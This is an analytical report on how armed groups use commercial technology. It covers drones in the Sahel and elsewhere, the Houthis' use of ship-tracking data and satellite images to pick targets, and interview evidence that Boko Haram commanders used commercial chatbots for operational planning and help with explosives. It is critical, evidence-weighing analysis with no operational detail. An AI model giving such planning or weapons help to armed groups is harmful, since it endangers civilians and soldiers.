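The 2018 total of 364 is also doubtful, because ACLED did not yet cover every country. According to its review of 2025, *What's driving conflict today*, it had reached global coverage only six years earlier. Any strikes missing from the 2018 total make the multiple too large, though the error may be small if the missing countries saw few drone strikes.

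Counts of groups are more useful for showing how far drones have spread. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that the number of non-state groups with at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states rose from 16 to 40. This is good evidence that many more groups use drones, but it doesn't show how much each group uses them, because a gang that carried out one drone attack counts the same as JNIM.

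Al Jazeera cites an ACLED figure of 469 armed groups that used a drone at least once in five years, "up from only 10" in 2020. This comparison is badly constructed because a five-year total will nearly always exceed a one-year count, even if the number of groups using drones each year is steady, since different groups may use them in different years.

Event counts are also a poor measure of harm. Between 2018 and 2025, Ukraine had almost half of all drone strike events and 16.5 percent of the deaths, while Palestine had 2.6 percent of the events and 22 percent of the deaths. Deaths per event were about 25 times as high in Palestine as in Ukraine. The aircraft, munitions, targets and number of individual strikes per event all differed.

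### What the drones changed

Lyammouri and Milnes, ACLED and the Global Peace Index all count drone attacks, but none estimates how many attacks or deaths there would have been if the groups had not had drones. The evidence on that question is indirect.

Drone attacks probably account for a small part of the killing in the Sahel. Camara, in *49 000 morts au Sahel*, reports the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' figure of 9,928 deaths there in a year. The 245 drone incidents average about 86 a year. If each had killed five people, the total would be 430 deaths a year, or about 4 percent of the Sahel figure. Five is an invented number, and probably a high one given Lyammouri's remarks about damage. The total also includes some incidents outside the Sahel.

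The comparison for ISWAP is similar. Even if all ten drone attacks ACLED counted had happened in 2025, they would equal only about 11 percent of the group's 92 attacks that year. Drones could still have helped with the other attacks through surveillance, but drone attacks themselves do not account for most of the increase from 2024.

It is harder to judge how much drones contribute when armed groups capture bases. JNIM and the FLA used FPV drones to help take parts of Kidal in April 2026, and seized a control station for the army's Turkish drones intact. But they also attacked several cities at once with ground forces. *Is the Malian military losing against JNIM?* (Nsaibia, 2026) notes that the Malian army and its Russian partners do not control the land or the main routes around their base at Anefis. An isolated garrison that cannot bring in fuel or reinforcements may fall whether or not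 its attackers have drones.

Garofalo (2026), in *From Insurgency to Regional Diffusion*, argues that JNIM has extended its reach without fundamentally changing its tactics. This is only modest evidence against the idea that drones transformed the group, because Garofalo's dataset covers a small selection of what the group did. It has 170 JNIM incidents from almost eight years, fewer than the number of drone incidents in Lyammouri and Milnes's data from under three years.

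Myanmar may be a stronger case for a large effect. ACLED ranks its civil war third in the world for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia, and judges that drones there help to decide battles. Resistance groups have used them heavily. Conditions differ from those in the Sahel, since Myanmar has hundreds of armed groups and donors abroad help with funding. The army now uses drones extensively as well.

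*The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025) examines whether drones have changed the balance of power in Mali, Chad and Sudan. It covers large combat drones, which mostly belong to governments, and finds that their effect depends on whether one side has privileged access to the technology and whether the fighting is regular or irregular. The same conditions probably matter for consumer drones. JNIM's advantage was greatest while the soldiers it attacked had neither drones of their own nor any defence against them.

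The alternatives to a drone depend on the job. For dropping a small explosive on a camp, the obvious substitute is a mortar, which JNIM and ISWAP both have. Observers could not agree on whether the attackers at Niamey had used drones or mortars, which suggests that the results can look much alike. A roadside bomb can destroy a vehicle, but someone has to place it in advance and wait, whereas a drone can follow a moving vehicle or reach a particular building from a distance. Lyammouri also told Al Jazeera that drones reduce the need to send suicide bombers. An attack that uses a drone instead might do no more damage, but the group keeps a fighter, and that gain would not appear in a count of deaths among its enemies.

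A group without a drone can use scouts or informants for surveillance. Lyammouri and Milnes add that public satellite images can be good enough for planning an attack on a base. But these images may be months old, and scouts get caught. Live video during an attack has the fewest good substitutes, and it is probably where a cheap drone adds the most capability.

Costs are also difficult to compare. Al Jazeera puts the price of a DJI Mavic, a common consumer model, at $500 to $700. At $500 each, the 25 drones at Gao and the estimated 180 used for practice would have cost about $100,000, not counting explosives or the time of 54 people. That is a lot to spend on an attack that caused no major visible damage. But Lyammouri and Milnes price an integrated defence at $2 million per site, plus $400,000 a year to run. If attacks like the one at Gao persuade armies to buy such systems, the FLA will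 have made them spend far more than it did, even without destroying anything.

An analyst could better estimate uplift by comparing changes in all attacks and deaths, with and without drones, between districts that JNIM's drones reached early and those they reached late. But JNIM presumably sent its drones where it already planned to fight hardest. Groups also train and scout before their first recorded strike. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate three months of preparation for JNIM's first attack and about 14 months for its cross-border assault in June 2025, so the period before the first recorded strike would not be free of drones. An unexpected interruption in supply, such as the arrest of a major smuggler, would allow a cleaner test, provided the arrest did not also cut off the group's other weapons.

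### The Mexican cartels and Ukraine

Much of the rise in cartel drone attacks in Mexico came before any training in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues count 5 attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023.

Ukraine's International Legion, which cartel members reportedly joined, was formed only after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. By then cartel drone attacks had risen about 21-fold. They roughly doubled in 2022, and the rate in early 2023 was about double that of 2022, so percentage growth was much slower after the invasion than before it. Training there may still have improved the cartels' flying later.

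Reuters' *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) links drone use in the Sahel to Ukraine in its headline. Ukraine is a likely source for the FPV and fibre-optic drones that appeared in the Sahel in 2025. It is a less obvious source for JNIM's usual method of dropping explosives from a quadcopter, which Islamic State was using in Mosul years before Russia's 2022 invasion.

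### How much of this is AI

Evidence from the Sahel suggests that very little of what armed groups do with consumer drones depends on AI. Lyammouri and Milnes sort the attacks into six tactics, none of which requires a drone to choose or recognise a target by itself. They grade attacks by the skill of the human pilot, which would make little sense if software were flying the drones.

The "swarm" at Gao does not meet definitions that require autonomy. It matches only the lowest tier of the US Government Accountability Office's definition, in which a ground station or a single drone can control the rest. A simpler explanation is that each pilot flew one drone at a time, which would have been possible with the reported 18 pilots and 25 drones in two waves.

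Consumer drones have automatic functions, such as holding a steady position in wind, and some can follow a moving object. Lyammouri and Milnes mention FLA operators "adjusting the lock" to hit a target again as it moved, which they treat as a sign of the operator's skill. The phrase could refer to tracking software or just to a pilot keeping the target in view.

The most direct claim to the contrary is Lyammouri's remark to Al Jazeera that offline AI tools help drones avoid detection and jamming. The article's example of such a tool is Mistral, a family of language models. Groups could use it to write training material or press releases, as Lyammouri says they do, but the article does not explain how it would help a drone in flight or identify an attack in which it did.

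State forces have gone much further with drone autonomy. According to the Global Peace Index, Ukraine's Saker Scout, approved for military use in September 2023, can recognise 64 types of Russian equipment and continue a strike after losing its radio link. Russia's V2U finds and selects targets without a link to an operator once it is in the air, and Ukrainian intelligence estimated that V2Us were making 30 to 50 flights a day by mid-2025. Both drones came from state arms programmes, though the V2U runs on a commercially available chip.

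When self-piloted drones were still in development, War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* predicted that AI would give terrorist groups new ways to threaten physical security. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, published by the same outlet in March, Fishman (2026) expects terrorist attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons "within the next few years". Fishman, who declares a commercial interest as co-founder of an AI safety company, cites no case of such an attack by a non-state group.

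His main argument is still serious. Armies hesitate to use a weapon that may hit the wrong person, while a group willing to attack civilians can tolerate far more mistakes. Free vision models that are too unreliable for an army could be good enough for such a group. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* points the other way, finding that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Automatic guidance does not yet clearly meet that description, but it could within a few years if manufacturers build it into ordinary drones.

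The forecast is also loosely worded. A consumer drone that follows a car while a person decides when to attack might already count as semi-autonomous. A stricter test would count only attacks in which the drone selected its target or completed the attack after losing contact with the pilot.

Video from a drone rarely shows whether a skilled pilot or a tracking program was guiding it, since the footage can look much the same. Investigators established how the V2U worked by examining aircraft that Ukrainian forces had intercepted. Nigerian forces have recovered intact drones from ISWAP, and a published examination of those drones' hardware and software would be better evidence than propaganda videos.

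## Ship-tracking data and commercial satellite images in Houthi attacks

An armed group that wants to attack ships linked to a particular country has to identify and locate them, and public data can help with both. A ship's AIS signal gives its name, position, course, speed, call sign and registration number. Crews type in some of this information by hand, and in July 2025 some used those entries to appeal to the Houthis, with messages such as "All Crew Muslim" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

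AIS does not show who owns a ship. Users can find the owner by looking up the ship's registration number, which stays the same when the ship changes its name or flag, in a shipping database. These databases list owners, operators and managers, and some record past port calls, but the entries can be months out of date. AIS positions are usually more reliable, although a crew can switch off the transmitter and jamming of satellite navigation can corrupt the position data.

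The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. They started with ships linked to Israel, then added ships bound for Israeli ports in December and American and British ships in January 2024. In May 2024 they also threatened any company whose ships had called at Israeli ports. Each time they widened their targets, they needed to know more about who owned and ran the ships passing Yemen.

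The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) works with a multinational naval partnership to advise shipping. Its monthly counts add up to 119 incidents between the Houthis and merchant ships by the end of February 2026, 111 of them by the end of November 2024 (JMIC, 2026). The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen counted at least 134 attacks between 15 November 2023 and 31 July 2024, while JMIC recorded about 88 incidents in the same period. The panel included attacks on American and British warships, which probably explains most of the difference. The Washington Institute, which also includes warships, counted more than a hundred attacks in the first year.

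Totals also depend on what counts as one attack. *The Houthi Campaign in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden* (Paes, 2024) starts from ACLED's data and counts attacks at different times or places separately. On 3 August 2024, the Houthis fired missiles at the container ship *Groton* twice, four and a half hours apart, and hit it the second time. This is two attacks and one hit under Paes's rule, but JMIC (2024) recorded a single incident.

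The Houthis were under heavy bombardment for much of this time. ACLED counted 774 airstrike events against them between January 2024 and May 2025. After 29 September 2025 they did not attack merchant ships for months, according to EUNAVFOR Aspides' *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *Houthis Claim Attack on Saudi Tankers in Red Sea* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they declared a naval blockade of Saudi Arabia and said they had struck two Saudi tankers.

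### Hit rates with AIS on and off

Some crews switch off their AIS near Yemen and others leave it on, which creates a rough natural experiment. If the Houthis depend on AIS, they should be less successful at attacking ships that have switched it off.

Aspides, the EU's naval mission in the Red Sea, said only 6 percent of Houthi missile attacks over eight months on ships with AIS off hit their targets, according to TradeWinds. That number means little without the rate for ships that kept transmitting. JMIC published figures for both groups, covering all weapons and counting any damage to the ship as a hit.

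| Period | AIS | Incidents | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2023 to 3 August 2024 | On | 43 | 20 | 47% |
| 19 November 2023 to 3 August 2024 | Off | 44 | 11 | 25% |
| 19 November 2023 to 19 October 2024 | On | 51 | About 24 | About 47% |
| 19 November 2023 to 19 October 2024 | Off | 51 | About 13 | About 25% |

The hit counts are calculated from the percentages JMIC gave for each combination of AIS status and result. For the shorter period, they match JMIC's totals exactly. The October edition, JMIC (2024), is less consistent. It lists 102 incidents but only 100 results, and its percentages imply 37 hits, but its stated total is 35. It also includes all the earlier incidents, so it does not independently confirm the earlier figures.

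In the raw figures, the Houthis hit ships with AIS on almost twice as often as ships with it off. If AIS caused the whole gap, they would have hit about 11 of the 43 transmitting ships, instead of 20, had those ships turned it off. The signal would then account for about nine of the 31 hits up to August 2024. With so few incidents, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 41 percentage points, or between one extra hit and about 18. This range assumes that the incidents were independent, which they may not have been, since some ships appear in the list more than once.

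One strength of the estimate is that the 25 percent hit rate against ships not broadcasting AIS reflects the Houthis' other means of finding them. This is close to the counterfactual needed to measure uplift, and few other records of armed groups using a commercial tool provide a similar comparison.

Aspides's numbers are harder to use. In Lloyd's List's *Shipping should return to the Red Sea, argues EU naval commander*, Rear Admiral Vasileios Gryparis, who commanded the mission, put the overall accuracy of Houthi attacks at less than 7 percent, compared with 36 percent in JMIC's data. Aspides may have counted individual weapons, including those that warships shot down, while JMIC counted incidents, each of which could involve several missiles fired at one ship.

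If the 7 percent and the 6 percent covered the same attacks, and half of those attacks were on ships with AIS off, as in JMIC's record, the rate for ships with AIS on would be below 8 percent, and turning AIS off would bring almost no benefit. The two figures more likely cover different weapons or months. If so, the difference between them does not measure the benefit of turning AIS off.

According to the same article, the EU's naval forces said the Houthis had not successfully targeted any ship with AIS off, but JMIC's account contradicts this. On 15 July 2024 an explosive drone boat hit and slightly damaged the tanker *Chios Lion* about 97 nautical miles from Al-Hudaydah. JMIC (2024) recorded that the tanker had its AIS off, and JMIC's dashboard lists ten other hits on ships with AIS off by early August. The claim may have been about missiles only, but even then it would conflict with the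 mission's 6 percent figure.

### Which ships go dark

Ships that go dark differ from other ships in ways that affect their chances of being attacked or hit. According to Lloyd's List Intelligence, ships made only 7 percent of transits in April 2024 and 5 percent in October without AIS, yet dark ships made up half of those the Houthis attacked. On these figures, the Houthis were about 14 to 19 times as likely to attack a dark ship on a given voyage as one that kept transmitting, and 7 to 10 times as likely to hit it.

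Owners with Israeli, American or British links had the most reason to switch off AIS, and the Houthis had the most reason to look for their ships, so the imbalance does not show that switching off AIS attracts missiles. But because the imbalance is so large, hit rates should be compared cautiously. Whatever made these owners so different may also have affected how well the Houthis aimed.

JMIC concluded instead from the even split of 43 and 44 that AIS did not appear to affect whether the Houthis targeted a ship. That would follow only if about half of all passing ships had AIS off, and that share is difficult to measure. Fuentes (2024), in *Does manipulating AIS data help ships avoid Houthi attacks?*, points out that a fall in AIS signals could mean that ships left the route or that they stayed and turned off their transmitters.

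Gryparis recommended switching AIS off at least 70 hours before entering the high-risk area, changing course and speed regularly, and passing at night, when Houthi spotters see less. A captain who did all of this might have escaped because of the night passage or the course and speed changes rather than because AIS was off. Some captains may also have switched AIS off only after an attack began, since British maritime authorities suggested in June 2024 that ships under attack consider doing so. JMIC's dashboard does not separate those cases from ships that had AIS off for days.

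Naval escorts may also account for some of the apparent benefit of going dark. Aspides had about three warships and reserved close protection for the ships at highest risk, which were probably also the most likely to go dark. When a warship shoots down a missile aimed at a merchant ship, JMIC records an attempted attack without a hit.

The hit rate also omits attacks that never took place because the Houthis could not find a ship. Suppose 100 threatened ships keep transmitting and another 100 identical ships go dark. The Houthis attack 20 of the transmitting ships and hit nine. They find and attack only eight of the dark ships and hit four. The hit rate is 45 percent for the transmitting ships and 50 percent for the dark ones, even though going dark cut the number of hits by more than half. The real hit rates could understate or overstate how much going dark protects ships.

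A better study would compare ships with similar owners in the same month and the same stretch of water, including those that passed unharmed. It would also record escorts, speed and when each crew switched off AIS. JMIC already classifies the ships in its incident list by their links to Israel, the United States and Britain, so even breaking down its AIS figures by those links would help.

Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. By August 2026, most tankers loading Saudi crude at Yanbu on the Red Sea had stopped transmitting their positions continuously. An analyst at the data firm Kpler said that every cargo loaded there since 23 July had involved a ship without continuous AIS coverage, according to MarineLink's *Saudi Red Sea Crude Exports Go Dark Amidst Houthi Attacks* (2026). Without continuously transmitting ships on that trade, analysts would have to compare Houthi results before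 and after the change. Many tankers also turned north towards Suez in those weeks, so any difference in results could be due to the new route.

Professional trackers struggled to measure cargo once the signals disappeared. For the week beginning 3 August, Vortexa estimated Yanbu's loadings at 2.38 million barrels a day, Kpler at 1.78 million and AXSMarine at 0.85 million. Kpler reported a sharp fall from the week before, while AXSMarine reported a rise. The firms disagreed even though they had satellite data to fill the gaps. Measuring cargo is a different problem from finding one tanker, but the disagreement makes it plausible that the Houthis also lost useful information.

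### Official advice and insurers' doubts

Naval authorities have mostly concluded that AIS helps the Houthis. JMIC (2025) tells shipping companies that "broadcasting on AIS is assessed to aid Houthi targeting", though it leaves them to decide whether to broadcast. In March 2026, the US Maritime Administration advised American-flagged ships to consider switching off AIS, according to Schuler's *New MARAD Advisory Urges Ships to Disable AIS Tracking in Red Sea* (2026). MarineLink's *Oil Tankers Continue to Change Course After Houthi Threats* (2026) reports that in July Aspides told ships that had recently visited Saudi ports to minimise AIS transmissions and limit public information about themselves.

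In an August 2025 update to *Updated threats to shipping in the Red Sea* (2023), the marine insurer Skuld found no conclusive evidence that disabling AIS makes the Houthis less likely to target a ship. In December 2025, Skuld called the evidence mixed. It also warned that rescuers may have trouble helping a ship that is not transmitting.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. JMIC's data suggest that Houthi attacks are less likely to hit ships that have turned off AIS, while Skuld was writing about whether the Houthis attack such ships at all. An insurer also pays for collisions, which are more likely when ships cannot see one another's signals, so it could reasonably advise a client to keep transmitting even if AIS helps the Houthis somewhat.

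In August 2025 the Houthis launched a service through which shipowners could request safe passage, and asked them to give 48 hours' notice and keep AIS on. This is some evidence that the Houthis value the signal. They may also have asked for it to avoid hitting ships they had no quarrel with, or to make foreign captains obey them.

### Attacks based on outdated records

Public data have helped the Houthis but have also led them to misidentify ships. On 23 March 2024 they fired ballistic missiles at the *Huang Pu*, a Chinese-operated tanker, although they had said they would spare Chinese ships. Older records tied the tanker to a British company. A month later they attacked the *Andromeda Star*, which was carrying Russian oil, and a Houthi spokesman called it British based on outdated ownership information. They made the same mistake in July with the *Pumba*, a Chinese-owned container ship.

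The Houthi attack on the container ship *Number 9* on 3 December 2023 is a weaker case. The Houthis called the ship Israeli, but the Israeli military denied that it had any connection to Israel. The Houthis may have relied on an old database entry, or their spokesman may have wanted the attack to sound justified.

JMIC's October 2024 dashboard lists 14 percent of incidents, or about 14 ships, under the category "outdated association". In June 2025, JMIC (2025) still found several ships in the area whose public records showed old details about the companies that ran them, and warned that this could put the ships at risk.

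These errors help identify the source of the targeting information. If the Houthis attack a ship over a connection that exists only in an old public record, they or someone advising them probably used that record. An analyst learns much less when the Houthis identify a ship correctly, because a good database, an Iranian intelligence officer or a port informer could have supplied the name.

JMIC classed 37 percent of incidents as having "no direct association", a label it applies when other ships in the same company had recently called at Israeli ports. The figure is therefore not the share of ships the Houthis attacked by accident or against their own rules. The Houthis had openly threatened such companies since May 2024, and JMIC cites this kind of company link as the reason for the attack on the *Chios Lion*. The category's share of incidents rose from 26 percent in early August to 37 percent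 in mid-October, and it accounts for nearly all the incidents added between the two dates. This suggests that the Houthis were following their wider target list, for which they needed fairly detailed company records.

Other attacks look accidental. In February 2024 the Houthis hit the *Star Iris*, which was carrying corn to Iran, their sponsor. That month they also struck the *Sea Champion*, which was bringing grain to a port they control. In May they claimed an attack on the *MSC Michela* in the Red Sea when the ship was in the Atlantic. On 2 September they hit the Saudi tanker *Amjad*, apparently mistaking it for the nearby *Blue Lagoon I*. A correct database would not have prevented that mistake, because the Houthis had trouble telling the two ships apart at sea.

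However, the Houthis were not firing at random. About 28 percent of incidents up to October 2024 involved ships that JMIC linked to Israel, even though those ships had more reason than almost any others to avoid the area. Most likely, the Houthis usually chose a ship for a reason, but sometimes relied on a bad record and sometimes hit a different ship from the one they had chosen. They may also have found some of their announced reasons after the attack, by looking up what they had hit. Skuld quotes JMIC's August 2025 finding that Houthi targeting followed "no consistent logic".

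How much the errors hurt the Houthis' campaign depends on its aim. An attack on a Chinese tanker failed if the aim was to punish Britain, but it may have worked better than an accurate attack if the aim was to frighten shipping companies, because owners with no link to Israel could no longer feel safe. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell from about 73 merchant ships a day in mid-December 2023 to about 33 the following year, according to the Lowy Institute. ACLED argues that the Houthis need only a few high-impact strikes to keep the sense of danger high, and Gryparis called fear their most effective weapon. If success is measured by lost traffic, missiles that miss also contribute to it, and precise ship-tracking adds less than the difference in hit rates implies.

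### Satellite images

There is much less evidence that the Houthis used commercial satellite images. On 17 April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company that runs a large group of imaging satellites, of "directly supporting" Houthi attacks on American interests. The *Financial Times* had reported that day that US officials believed the company's images were helping the Houthis target warships and merchant vessels. Chang Guang called the accusation a fabrication.

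The State Department published no images, sales records or delivery dates, though it may have had good intelligence that it could not release. The company's denial isn't proof either. The public record contains only the accusation and the denial, which do not establish that the Houthis received images, got them in time to use them, or hit anything as a result. On the evidence ladder, this is a disputed claim about use.

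The delivery time of a satellite image matters because ships move. A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 km in an hour, so yesterday's image cannot locate it today. An image that arrived within minutes could reveal a warship or another ship that isn't broadcasting its position, which the Houthis could not find in ship-tracking data. A claim that the Houthis receive images in near real time is therefore far more serious than a claim that they buy them, and it needs its own evidence, such as records of when a satellite passed over and when the customer received the file.

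The Houthis have also claimed attacks on the oil facilities at Yanbu and the Jazan refinery. Unlike ships, these targets don't move, and free online images of such sites have been available for years, so a new commercial satellite image might add little except a view of the damage after an attack.

Insurgents used free satellite images well before the Houthi campaign. In January 2007 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that British troops in Basra had found Google Earth printouts in the homes of Iraqi insurgents, showing buildings and tents inside British bases. Google later replaced its pictures of the area with older ones. The printouts are strong evidence that insurgents used the images, but they do not establish that the insurgents' mortars became more accurate. People who lived in Basra could also have got similar information by walking past the bases or asking somebody who worked inside.

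Governments and companies have tried to limit such images. A US law from the 1990s restricts the detail of American companies' images of Israel. Regulators relaxed the limit from a resolution of two metres to 40 centimetres in 2020, after foreign companies had begun to sell sharper images. American providers also delayed or withheld some images of Gaza in late 2023. In March 2025 the US government temporarily stopped supplying Ukraine with commercial images, which showed that a provider can withdraw images from a customer that depends on them.

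American restrictions on satellite images do little against a group that can buy them from a Chinese company or receive them from a friendly state. The restrictions also affect journalists and aid workers, who use the same images to document the war. But if researchers knew that a group had been using the images, they could check whether its attacks changed when a sudden restriction cut off access.

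### Separating public data from Iranian help

Iran supplied the Houthis with missile parts, training and intelligence. Early in the campaign, Iranian ships in the area reportedly passed them information from radar and intercepted signals. JNIM could use the same ship-tracking websites, but it has no anti-ship missiles and controls no coastline.

AIS and Iranian weapons also make each other more useful. JMIC estimated that Houthi missiles could reach about 1,700 km, far beyond what a spotter on the shore can see, so the Houthis need another way to locate ships to use that range against them. Location data would also be of little use to the group without weapons that could reach the ships. Analysts therefore cannot neatly divide the hits between the website and Iran. They could at most use JMIC's hit rates to estimate how much AIS added for a group that already had the missiles.

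The departure of an Iranian ship provides a rough test of how much the Houthis depended on Iranian intelligence. The *Behshad*, which Western officials believed was spying for the Houthis, left the Gulf of Aden in mid-April 2024 and did not return in the following months. If the ship had been essential, attacks should have fallen and stayed low, but JMIC recorded seven incidents in April, four in May and 17 in June. The Houthis may have found other sources by then, including AIS, though Iranian warships still visited the area and the Houthis were sending out more of their own small boats.

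Spotters in fishing vessels are the least technological of the alternatives. Gryparis said that drone boats and drones needing precise aim still relied largely on these spotters and on operators who could see the target. In July 2025, the Houthis sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C* in attacks that Skuld describes as relying heavily on small craft and rocket-propelled grenades. The crews may have used AIS to decide where to wait, but they no longer needed it once they could see a ship.

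A security source told Insurance Journal that Houthi intelligence preparation was "much deeper" than the messages crews were putting on AIS. Ships from the wider fleets of both sunken vessels had called at Israeli ports in the previous year. The Houthis could have learned this from Iranian intelligence or, since port calls are public, by patiently searching a shipping database.

Several kinds of evidence could show which sources the Houthis used to find ships. Providers' account records could show whether anyone connected to the Houthis looked up a ship shortly before they attacked it. If a provider corrected an ownership record and the Houthis kept choosing targets based on the old one, they were probably working from a saved copy or a private list. Repeated accurate attacks far from shore on ships that had turned off AIS would suggest help from radar, patrol boats or satellites. A tracking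 company could also delay its public map of the Red Sea by a few hours for some weeks. If attacks then became less accurate against ships transmitting AIS but not against those with it off, the Houthis were probably using the public map. However, they can also receive AIS signals directly from boats, and shipping companies might object to the experiment.

### Whether the Houthis used AI

JMIC, Aspides, Skuld and Lloyd's List describe the Houthis using ship-tracking signals, company records, spotters and drones, but none describes them using AI to analyse this information. The accusation against Chang Guang concerned supplying images and did not establish that anyone on the Houthi side used software to find ships in them.

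AI would have been most useful when the Houthis widened their target list in May 2024, because someone then had to match thousands of ships to companies and companies to port calls. But a clerk with a spreadsheet could have done that work in a few weeks, and the list of threatened companies did not have to be complete. The Houthis publicly named 64 companies in the summer of 2025, few enough for a small office to research by hand. A language model would have been faster, but it might also have misidentified the *Huang Pu* as British if it used the same old records.

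The Houthis could have used AI without outsiders knowing, because a search of ship ownership records produces the same target list whether a person or a model does it. Evidence would have to come from seized computers, defectors or, if they used a hosted model, the provider's logs.

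## Chatbots inside Boko Haram: the evidence from former members

Defectors have supplied the kind of evidence about Boko Haram that is missing for the Houthis. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews in north-eastern Nigeria with 27 former members of ISWAP and JAS, which she treats as two factions of Boko Haram. On 10 July 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which takes its title from a former commander's remark.

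Until then, outsiders had mostly judged how such groups used AI from traces in internet forums and Telegram channels, where they mostly found propaganda, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described the use of AI by African terrorist groups as emerging, "with little sophistication". That may have been a fair reading of the online evidence, but AI use on a laptop in a camp would not show up on Telegram.

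### The interviewees and the dates

The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. They were the right people to ask, because both factions kept lower-ranking fighters away from the chatbots. Juelich told France 24 that it is hard to get people to talk about this subject, and she credited her access to almost a decade of work on the group and a lot of trust-building. The people who trusted her enough to talk are not a random sample, so the interviews can show that some commanders used chatbots, but not how many.

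The study's 57 interviews came from 27 people, an average of about two each. Repeat interviews help an interviewer check whether a person's story changes, but they do not add witnesses. Some findings rest on far fewer than 27 people. At most about ten talked about using AI to build bombs, judging by what Juelich told Al Jazeera in an article republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026).

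Juelich, who conducted the interviews, writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that they took place in summer 2025 and early 2026. Press reports disagree about the dates. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some interviews in 2025. France 24 puts the last of them in mid-2025, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026.

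The earlier dates seem to be the period the interviewees described. According to an AFP interview with Juelich in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that period ran from 2023 through 2024, and one former member could speak about 2025. ADF Magazine's statement that the interviewees were last involved in 2024 must therefore be true of most of them but not all.

Nearly all the interviewees had left before ISWAP's attacks rose sharply in 2025, so they could not have known what caused the increase.

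### What the former members described

Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to ISWAP's camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders to use chatbots, according to HSToday. Between 30 and 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops and afterwards gave advice online. Former JAS members said their faction also received training, but from different jihadist contacts.

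Both factions then set up dedicated AI units, which put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained others. A former JAS commander described 23 people working in a solar-powered room. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports teams of five to 20 people, so either that unit was unusually large or he counted people whom others left out. The units also managed paid accounts on several services, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

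Only mid-ranking commanders and their superiors could use the tools. In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a Lawfare podcast, Juelich explains that the leaders rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers, and that they restrict phones and internet access in the same way. The restriction also limits how much a chatbot can contribute, because a fighter with a question has to pass it up to somebody with an account and wait for the answer. This delay is a much bigger problem during a raid than in the week before one.

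Former members said they used AI before operations for planning and help with weapons, during them to adjust tactics, and afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. Some said the group had considered weapons capable of mass casualties, but its actual use of AI remained conventional.

Juelich's interviewees also complained that the chatbots gave inaccurate answers, and said they sometimes had to "supplement with our brain". Some fighters died in experiments with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the fighters had carried them out badly. Either way, an estimate of uplift has to count those deaths against whatever the group gained.

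The study suggests that similar training has probably reached other branches of Islamic State, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its provinces. This inference is reasonable, but the interviews cover only two factions in one region.

### Claims the study does not make

According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. It also does not test whether the group's methods would work against current safeguards.

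One quotation seems to conflict with this. ASIS International quotes the report as describing improvements that together enabled operations that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. But an operation that needs several improvements does not necessarily need AI for any of them. The passage also concerns recruits with knowledge of aviation and airport security, which sounds more like a general illustration than an event around Lake Chad.

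Juelich said in the podcast that even when a group becomes more powerful, so many other things have changed that it is hard to attribute the improvement to AI. Daniel Byman was less careful in his editorial note to her December article, where he described Boko Haram as having used AI to "make itself more deadly".

In the same podcast, Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, gave a rough estimate of 5 or 10 percent improvement in particular activities, perhaps 20, and only in some organisations. These figures reflect her impressions of terrorist groups in general and were not calculated from the interviews. Graig Klein of Leiden University takes a similar view in the university's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), calling AI a "force multiplier" that improves existing tactics and does not create new forms of terrorism.

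Gains of that size would multiply if they applied to the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity at once, but the interviews do not provide a figure for any of the three.

### Smaller raiding parties

One former fighter told Juelich that his side once sent 200 men on an attack because it had that many available, and lost 60 of them. He said that with the help of AI, they learned that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense.

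If he is right about the chatbot, the story is evidence of use, the second step of the evidence ladder. It would reach the third step, better task performance, only if the advice was better than what the commanders would have decided without it. After 60 men died, the commanders could have decided without the chatbot to send fewer next time.

The foreign jihadists who brought the laptops and gave the chatbot lessons could also easily have recommended smaller units themselves. Zenn (2026), in *Caucasian Foreign Fighters Confirmed in ISWAP's Ranks in Nigeria*, describes growing tactical exchanges between ISWAP and Islamic State's branch in the Sahel, and photographs that suggest the presence of Caucasian fighters. This makes the interviewees' stories about "white guys" who came to teach them more believable. It also means that ISWAP had human advisers who could have brought about the same changes.

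Lower casualties would not prove that the new tactic worked, since a party of 20 cannot lose 60 men. If eight of the 20 die, the group loses far fewer fighters than before, but each man's risk of death rises from 30 to 40 percent. An analyst would have to compare losses per fighter and what each raid achieved.

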